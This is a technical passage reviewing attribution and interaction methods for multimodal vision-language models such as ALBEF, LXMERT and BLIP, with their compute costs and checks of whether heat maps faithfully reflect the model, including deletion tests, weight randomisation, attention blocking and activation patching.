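Hessel and Lee avoid masks by using other real pictures and captions. Their additive approximation, described earlier, is called EMAP. It needs the model's score for every combination of $N$ texts and $N$ images:

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

The difference between $f$ and $\hat f$ is the part that depends on the combination of text and image. Using $\hat f$ in place of $f$ also cut LXMERT's accuracy on GQA, another set of questions about pictures, from 60.3% to 41.0%. Seven tasks, such as classifying social media posts, had data that their creators had not balanced to require both inputs. On these, the same substitution often made little or no difference, so a model with cross-attention may make little use of it.

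*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) adds scores for individual words and patches, which EMAP lacks. It splits the output into the same additive and interaction parts as EMAP, then explains each with LIME, which hides random pieces of an input and fits a linear model to the results. When LXMERT answered "glass" to a question about what a table was made of, the explanation of the additive part highlighted a bottle, a wine glass and the table, while that of the interaction part highlighted only the table.

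On artificial data with a known answer, DIME's explanations of the interaction part had a correlation of about 0.95 with the truth, compared with about 0.64 for plain LIME. When Lyu and colleagues changed the question, the additive explanation of the image hardly changed, while the interaction explanation changed a lot. The stability of the additive explanation is almost guaranteed, because its formula averages over many questions.

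DIME is probably more useful for question answering than for matching. A picture of glass objects makes the answer "glass" likely whatever the question, but few pictures match most captions. For ALBEF's matching score, the additive part should be small for most pairs, so the explanation of the interaction part would look much like an explanation of the whole score.

InterSHAP reduces the question to one number, the share of the output due to interaction between modalities. *MSCR* (2026) defines a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with the others. If $m_I$ and $m_T$ are the main effects of image and text and $c$ is their interaction, the share for one input is

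$$\frac{|c|}{|m_I|+|m_T|+|c|}$$

In the glioma paper's example, the output is 0.4 with tissue images alone, 0.6 with gene data alone and 1.05 with both. The interaction is 0.05, or 4.8% of the combined output. The paper reports 2.4% because it counts half of the interaction toward the tissue images' main effect.

Reported shares are often small, even for models designed to combine their inputs. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a training objective meant to encourage interaction raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour detection dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. The share should be much higher for a matching score. If ALBEF's log-odds were −4 with either or both inputs hidden and 5 with both visible, the share would be 100%.

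### What these methods would cost on ALBEF

For example, a caption of ten words and a picture of 16 tiles have 26 parts and 160 word-tile pairs. The table gives the number of complete ALBEF runs if no earlier results are reused. The times assume about 25 milliseconds per run, based on Parcalabescu and Frank's timing on the Titan X. Newer hardware would be much faster.

| Method | Result | Runs | Time |
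|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | One value per part | 53 | 1.3 seconds |
| EMAP, 500 pairs | Additive part of each score | 250,000 for all 500 | 1.7 hours |
| FIxLIP, ten runs per term | Values for parts and pairs | 3,520 | 1.5 minutes |
| MultiSHAP, $K=128$ | One value per word-tile pair | about 20,000 | 8 minutes |
| DIME, 100 pairs and 1,000 masks | Additive and interaction maps for one modality | 100,000, plus 10,000 once | 45 minutes |

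The FIxLIP row is based on 352 terms: a constant, 26 parts and 325 pairs. Ten runs per term is a rough starting point, so a user should check that the values stay stable as the number of runs increases. Using ALBEF's 576 patches instead of the tiles would give more than 171,000 pairs, and the method would need the same kind of filtering as for larger versions of CLIP.

Baniecki and colleagues speed up FIxLIP on dual encoders by encoding a set of masked images and a set of masked captions, then scoring every image-caption pair. For CLIP, each extra pair requires only a dot product. With 49 patches and ten words, about 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions give over two million scores.

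ALBEF has to run its multimodal encoder for every combination of masked image and masked caption, but it has to encode each masked image only once. The image vectors stay fixed during fusion, so their cross-attention keys and values can also be computed once and reused. Each combination then requires passing about ten text vectors through six layers, while encoding an image requires passing 577 vectors through 12. Fusion therefore takes roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic of encoding an image. Combining 512 masked images with 256 masked captions would give 131,072 scores for about the arithmetic of 2,000 ordinary runs. BLIP's matching score allows the same reuse, but LXMERT's doesn't, because its image vectors change with the caption.

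Because the masks are reused, the scores provide less information than the same number of scores from independent masks. Baniecki and colleagues prove that their estimate of the squared error remains unbiased, but their worst-case bound on its variance is much weaker than for independent masks. For 512 masked pictures and 256 masked captions, the bound is the same as for about 170 independent masks. Their tests on CLIP suggest that the method does well in practice, but they covered only dual encoders. A follow-up on a medical model, *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026), also covers only dual encoders. Anyone who applies FIxLIP to ALBEF's matching score should therefore repeat the calculation with fresh masks and keep only the interactions that are similar both times.

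## Checking whether an explanation reflects the model

Every method described so far returns a heat map, even if the code contains a mistake or the highlighted regions had no effect on the model's output. Four checks catch most failures on a fused encoder such as ALBEF. They are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and a map that fails an early check isn't worth testing further.

### Confirm that the score hasn't changed

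Attribution code often rewrites part of the network. For example, fast attention routines don't store the attention map, so the code replaces them with slower ones that do. A single missing scaling factor would make the result an explanation of a different model. Researchers can rule this out by running the original and the rewritten ALBEF on a few hundred pairs and comparing the log-odds, which should agree to within rounding error.

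Wood and colleagues report such a check for the rock classifier on which they tried simplified versions of Chefer's rules. They replaced every self-attention module in the image encoders with an explicit version, and no logit changed by more than 0.0000112. The single-head CLIP used for Grad-ECLIP's maps is an example of failure, since it scored a mismatched image-text pair above two matched ones.

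If the score for the same image-text pair varies between runs, the model is probably still in training mode, where dropout randomly disables parts of the network. Gradients need a separate test, because the score can be correct even when the code blocks a path the gradient should follow. Raising one attention weight by 0.001 should change the log-odds by about 0.001 times the gradient for that weight.

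### Delete and insert patches and words

For the matching score, the deletion test removes patches in one run, with the caption intact, and words in another, with the picture intact. The insertion test starts with the patches or words removed and adds them back. Every curve needs to be compared with curves from random patch or word orders on the same image-caption pair, and a map fails if its deletion curve falls no faster than the random ones.

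The match probability is a poor quantity to plot because it saturates. If removing the frisbee lowers a pair's log-odds from 6.9 to 3.9, the probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.980, so the curve looks flat even though much of the evidence is gone. Plotting log-odds avoids this, but they may keep falling after the match has broken down, for example from −3 to −9, and this uninformative stretch can dominate the area under the curve.

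*Saliency-R1* (2026) handles this on a chat model by rescaling the log-likelihood so that a blank picture gives 0 and the intact one gives 1, and by reporting the result after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. For ALBEF's log-odds $s_k$ after step $k$, the same rescaling is

$$\tilde s_k=\frac{s_k-s_{\text{blank}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{blank}}}$$

This rescaling makes matched pairs comparable. But for a mismatched pair, the blank and intact pictures may give nearly equal log-odds, so the denominator is close to zero and the rescaled curve is mostly noise.

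Unnatural inputs are harder to deal with, because the score may fall just because a half-masked picture looks broken. Comparing the result with random masking orders only partly corrects for this. Masking guided by a good map removes the dog as one compact region and may leave a dog-shaped hole that still reveals the animal, while masking guided by a noisy map scatters holes across the picture and can damage it faster. Repeating the test with a different filler, such as blur or patches from another photograph, shows which results depend on the filler.

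### Delete from both sides at once

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on image and text separately, which is standard practice. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that this method fails when image and text carry the same information. If either is enough for the answer, the text alone keeps the model's confidence at 1 after the important patches are removed, so the deletion test gives a perfect map the worst possible score. In the insertion test, confidence is already 1 when the image is blank, so even a random map gets the best possible score.

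Researchers ranked eight attribution methods and a random baseline using deletion and insertion tests, first on images and then on words. They used three chat models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5) and questions from three benchmarks. Across all the data, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was −0.06. It was 0.22 on RePOPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, and 0.50 on MMStar, whose creators tried to exclude questions that can be answered without the picture. These values are very uncertain because only nine items were ranked. A method may also be better at explaining images than words, so disagreement between the rankings doesn't prove that the tests are faulty.

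Their alternative removes patches and words together. Let $f(I,T)$ be the model's confidence, $I_k$ and $T_k$ the highest-ranked fraction $k$ of the patches and words, and $\varnothing$ a blank input. The deletion and insertion parts are

$$D(k)=f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T)$$

$$N(k)=f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,\varnothing)-f(\varnothing,T_k)+f(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

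The score, called synergistic faithfulness, is the average of the areas under the two curves. Both curves use the four-term interaction from the discussion of masking, applied to groups of patches and words. With ten steps, the metric needs 62 model runs. It took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 seconds for a Shapley interaction calculation, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.92. The Shapley calculation treated the same top-ranked patches and words as two players, so the agreement validates the faster calculation but not the underlying definition of faithfulness.

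| Method | Average score | Advantage over random, adjusted for model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| GAME | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The three leading methods all combine attention from many layers. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for chat models, barely beat random. Scores varied across examples, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14, so the ranking holds for averages but is a poor guide to the quality of any one map.

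The metric also scores a random map above a perfect one in the case that motivated it, where either input alone is enough for the prediction. If either input alone gives a confidence of 1 and two blanks give 0, a perfect map scores $1-1-1+0=-1$ on both insertion and deletion. A random map ranks the important parts lower, so its score is less negative. This happens because the metric gives higher scores to maps that identify positive interactions, and a faithful map of a redundant example has none. The metric should work better on ALBEF's matching score, since a match normally needs both the picture and the caption, but Ky and colleagues didn't test such a model.

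### A deletion test on a fused model of rock images

Wood and colleagues compare several kinds of map on one model with cross-attention. The model, LITHOS, classifies mineral grains into 25 categories from two photographs of the same grain, one in plane-polarised and one in cross-polarised light. Each photograph has its own ViT-L/16 encoder, and later layers use cross-attention to exchange information between the two. The model takes no text, so the results are more relevant to fusion in general than to captions.

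The study compares five procedures. Grad-CAM and a simplified Chefer method, which combines gradient-weighted self-attention across layers, both work inside each encoder. A second Chefer variant averages gradient-weighted cross-attention over the fusion layers. The fourth procedure uses the same cross-attention without gradients, and the fifth is rollout.

The test used 30 correctly classified grains from 29 thin sections of rock, five grains from each of six categories. For each map, the experimenters divided one photograph into small regions, ranked them, and replaced them in 20 steps with the photograph's average colour. The other photograph stayed intact. If $P(x)$ is the probability of the true class once a fraction $x$ of the regions is gone, the score estimates

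$$1-\int_0^1\frac{P(x)}{P(0)}\,dx$$

A higher score means an earlier or larger fall. Random orders scored 0.145 in plane-polarised light and 0.183 in cross-polarised light. The table gives each method's difference from random, with 95% intervals widened to account for the study's 41 comparisons.

| Method | Plane-polarised | Cross-polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM in each encoder | 0.005 (−0.047 to 0.057) | 0.048 (−0.021 to 0.117) |
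| Chefer, self-attention | 0.031 (−0.035 to 0.098) | 0.057 (−0.035 to 0.150) |
| Chefer, cross-attention | −0.043 (−0.097 to 0.011) | 0.027 (−0.072 to 0.126) |
| Cross-attention, no gradients | −0.024 (−0.080 to 0.033) | −0.019 (−0.098 to 0.061) |
| Rollout | −0.031 (−0.078 to 0.015) | 0.015 (−0.065 to 0.096) |

All 41 intervals include zero, so the study can't show that any method beats random or that one beats another. If the intervals had not been widened, four of the ten in the table would exclude zero, two of them on the wrong side of zero. Adding gradients to the cross-attention raised the estimate in one kind of light and lowered it in the other, so the results don't support the idea that gradients reliably improve such maps.

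The sample was too small for effects of this size. If Grad-CAM's advantage of 0.048 is real, just raising the lower end of its interval to zero would take about 60 thin sections. The intact photograph also limits how far the probability can fall. In a separate sample of 706 grains, replacing a whole photograph with its average colour lowered the true class's probability by an average of 0.281 for plane-polarised light and 0.419 for cross-polarised light.

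Of the 360 scores, 39 were negative because deletion gave the true class a higher probability on average than the original picture did. For the two grains that the study illustrates, all the maps that centred on the grain came from the photograph where it stood out most from its surroundings. A geologist might find such a map convincing even if it mostly followed contrast.

### Randomise weights and swap captions

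A map that explains what ALBEF learned should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The test randomizes the final matching layer first, then the fusion layers from last to first, and recomputes the map after each step. A raw attention map from the third fusion layer can't change when layers four to six are randomized, because its calculation doesn't use them. ALBEF's gradient-weighted map can change, but it keeps part of the old pattern because it is multiplied by the unchanged attention weights.

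SplitLRP, a relevance method, clearly failed a randomisation check in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). After random weights replaced the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The maps' similarity to the originals in local image structure, however, was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the result can depend on how one compares them. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that Grad-CAM was almost insensitive to randomisation on ViT-B/16, the architecture of ALBEF's image encoder.

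Passing the test is weak evidence, since a map of pure noise also changes. The test is also easy to get wrong. Wood and colleagues left their test out of the results because the code hadn't isolated the intended change.

Swapping captions tests an explanation with real weights and real inputs. Suppose ALBEF gives a photograph log-odds of 4 with "a dog catching a red frisbee" and −3 with "a dog catching a blue frisbee". If the image maps for the two captions are nearly identical before any rescaling for display, they don't show what the model used to reject the second caption. A map may fail this test only because it keeps just the positive evidence, so the second caption also needs a map of the negated score, $-s$. A paraphrase such as "a red frisbee caught by a dog" is a useful control. If it leaves the score almost unchanged, the image map should stay much the same.

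### Block links and copy activations

The remaining check changes the model's internal computation by blocking attention links. Setting a link's query-key score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its attention weight zero. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) does this in chat models. In ALBEF, one could block attention from all text tokens to the twenty brightest patches on a map. If the map reflects the model, the log-odds should fall further than they do after blocking twenty random patches.

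In ALBEF's cross-attention, blocking some image patches shifts attention onto the others, and blocking every image token leaves the softmax undefined. In chat models, the attention can move to the text instead, which causes other problems. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) blocked selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B from comparing two images, and accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points. But for 53% of the examples, blocking pushed the size of the model's internal vectors outside its normal range. In a subset of 500 examples, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points among those that stayed within that range. The paper therefore adds two tests that would also work in ALBEF. They keep the total attention on the first image the same but spread it evenly or shuffle it among that image's tokens.

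Activation patching copies an internal result from one run of the model into another. The "clean" run uses the original input and the "corrupted" run an altered one. If $s_{\text{patched}}$ is the corrupted run's score after copying, the restored share is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this to the question-answering version of BLIP, using the answer's probability as the score. They multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise, then restored one text token's vector at one layer at a time. On average over 200 questions about colour, restoring a token in the question encoder had a marked effect only in the last of its 12 layers. They suggested that either the image doesn't matter until the end or the last layers override what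 came before.

The second interpretation is more likely given the architecture. A token restored at the fourth layer attends to the corrupted image in eight more layers, each of which can undo the repair. ALBEF would behave the same way, so a small restored share in an early layer doesn't mean that the layer is unimportant. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) restores three neighbouring layers together to catch information spread across them. Restoring the image vectors themselves is simpler in ALBEF, because all six fusion layers use the same ones.

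Because noise causes problems of its own, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced it with a second real photograph that differs in one respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. With these pairs, the feed-forward steps in BLIP's middle layers had clear effects, whereas with noise only those in the last layer did. When they patched individual cross-attention heads, only head 0 of layer 3 (counting from zero) consistently mattered for both image and text changes. Its attention fell on the named object.

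Another influential head, head 3 of layer 5, attended away from the object, so its raw attention map would leave the object blank. Golovanevsky and colleagues inferred the heads' roles from where they attend, so those roles are less certain than the finding that the heads affect the answer.

Later work has refined the method. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a single attribute, object or relation in the image before patching. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces failures in combining text and image to the middle and late cross-attention layers of generative models, and to the final pooling and projection steps of contrastive models.

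The result can depend on which tokens are copied. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine chat models on pictures such as a blue banana. Copying only the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of answers, while copying the whole sequence gave very different results. ALBEF has the opposite problem, because its class token belongs to the text and the matching score is computed from that token's final vector. Copying that vector therefore restores the whole score by construction.

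To test a heat map this way, we can use the red-frisbee photograph and an edited version in which the frisbee is blue, keeping "red" in the caption for both. Suppose the log-odds are 4 for the original and −3 for the edited version. We then copy the image vectors of the map's twenty brightest patches from the original's run into the edited version's run. If the log-odds rise to 1.2, those patches restore $4.2/7=60\%$ of the difference, which we can compare with the result for twenty random patches. Both pictures look natural, so this avoids the worst problem of deletion. However, it tests only the evidence that differs between the pictures, and each vector also carries some information from neighbouring patches.

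### Why human boxes aren't enough

Agreement with human-drawn boxes, as in ALBEF's RefCOCO+ results, measures grounding, not faithfulness. The two are easily confused, as in Ky and colleagues' opening example. They treat a human-drawn box around a tennis racket as the perfect explanation for "Is there a tennis racket?" Deleting the racket hardly changes the model's confidence, and they conclude that the deletion test has failed. But if the model can answer without seeing the racket, the box was never a faithful explanation, and the deletion test is correct to produce a flat curve.

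*Where To Look?* (2026) uses activation patching to measure the causal contribution of parts of a vision encoder, and measures their overlap with the object separately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts comparison with expert annotations last among its validation steps for Grad-CAM, after randomisation and deletion. This order is sensible because once a map has passed the other checks, poor overlap may show that the model relies on the wrong thing.

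### Models with a known strategy

Explanations would be easier to judge if one knew how the model reached its answer. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, trained two copies of MDETR, an object detector that also takes text, on questions about grids of coloured shapes. A typical question asks how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. One copy was trained on grids that also had red squares elsewhere, so it had to use the spatial relation. The other copy's training grids had no red squares elsewhere, so it could just count all the red squares.

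The shortcut model answered every question correctly on its own kind of grid but only 49% of questions on the other kind. On sparse grids with extra squares, it correctly answered 8% of the counting questions with two reference objects, while the spatial model answered all of them correctly. An attribution method should therefore give clearly different explanations for the two models.

Belsare and colleagues compared maps from three methods by the share of attribution that fell on the correct objects. For MultiViz, a gradient-based method, the share was about 44% for both models. For MultiSHAP, it was 61.6% for the spatial model and 68.9% for the shortcut model. MultiSHAP's maps overlapped the correct objects best, but they also highlighted matching shapes in the wrong places. DIME's maps were so diffuse that they often covered the correct objects by accident.

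MultiViz's failure to tell the models apart is hard to excuse, but the case against MultiSHAP is weaker. Moving a red square to the left of the circle changes the answer, although Belsare and colleagues say that changing a distractor can't. MultiSHAP also hides parts of the grid, and once the blue circle is hidden, the input no longer shows which red squares should count. Some of the highlighted distractors may reflect how the spatial model handles these incomplete inputs.

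Two other methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, measured how much of the output comes from interaction between image and text. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's output to interaction. A large share makes sense because counting red squares requires combining the words "red squares" with the picture, but Belsare and colleagues call this result a hallucination.

They also expected the share to rise with the number of reference objects in the spatial model. As the number rose from one to three, the share fell from 0.821 to 0.673 with EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 with InterSHAP. But the share measures interaction between image and text, not the number of reasoning steps. Answers to the longer questions can also be easier to guess. In sparse grids with three reference objects, for example, "1" was the correct count 37.2% of the time.

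The paired design is more valuable than some of the conclusions drawn from it. One could apply it to ALBEF by fine-tuning one copy on captions that differ only in colour and another on captions that differ only in the object, then checking whether an attribution method's maps differ between the two copies.

### What a published heat map must state

These checks are of little use to readers who can't reproduce the map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution rests on choices such as what counts as an absent input, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Wall and colleagues ask for the feature representation, gradient target, token handling, aggregation and spatial reconstruction. For a fused encoder such as ALBEF, a published map should come with at least the following:

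- Score: the model checkpoint, whether the map explains the contrastive or the matching score, and whether the calculation used log-odds or probability.
- Layer: which attention layers contributed, how the researchers chose or combined them, and whether they used human boxes to do so.
- Heads: whether the code kept the original heads, and how it averaged, weighted or selected them.
- Words: the full caption, and whether the map uses the class token's row, one word's row or an average, including any special tokens.
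- Gradient treatment: whether each attention weight kept its own gradient or shared a pooled one, which parts of the network counted as constants, and when the code removed negative values.
- Masking: what replaced hidden patches and words, how many went at each step, how many random orders served as a baseline, and how much the results varied between image-text pairs.
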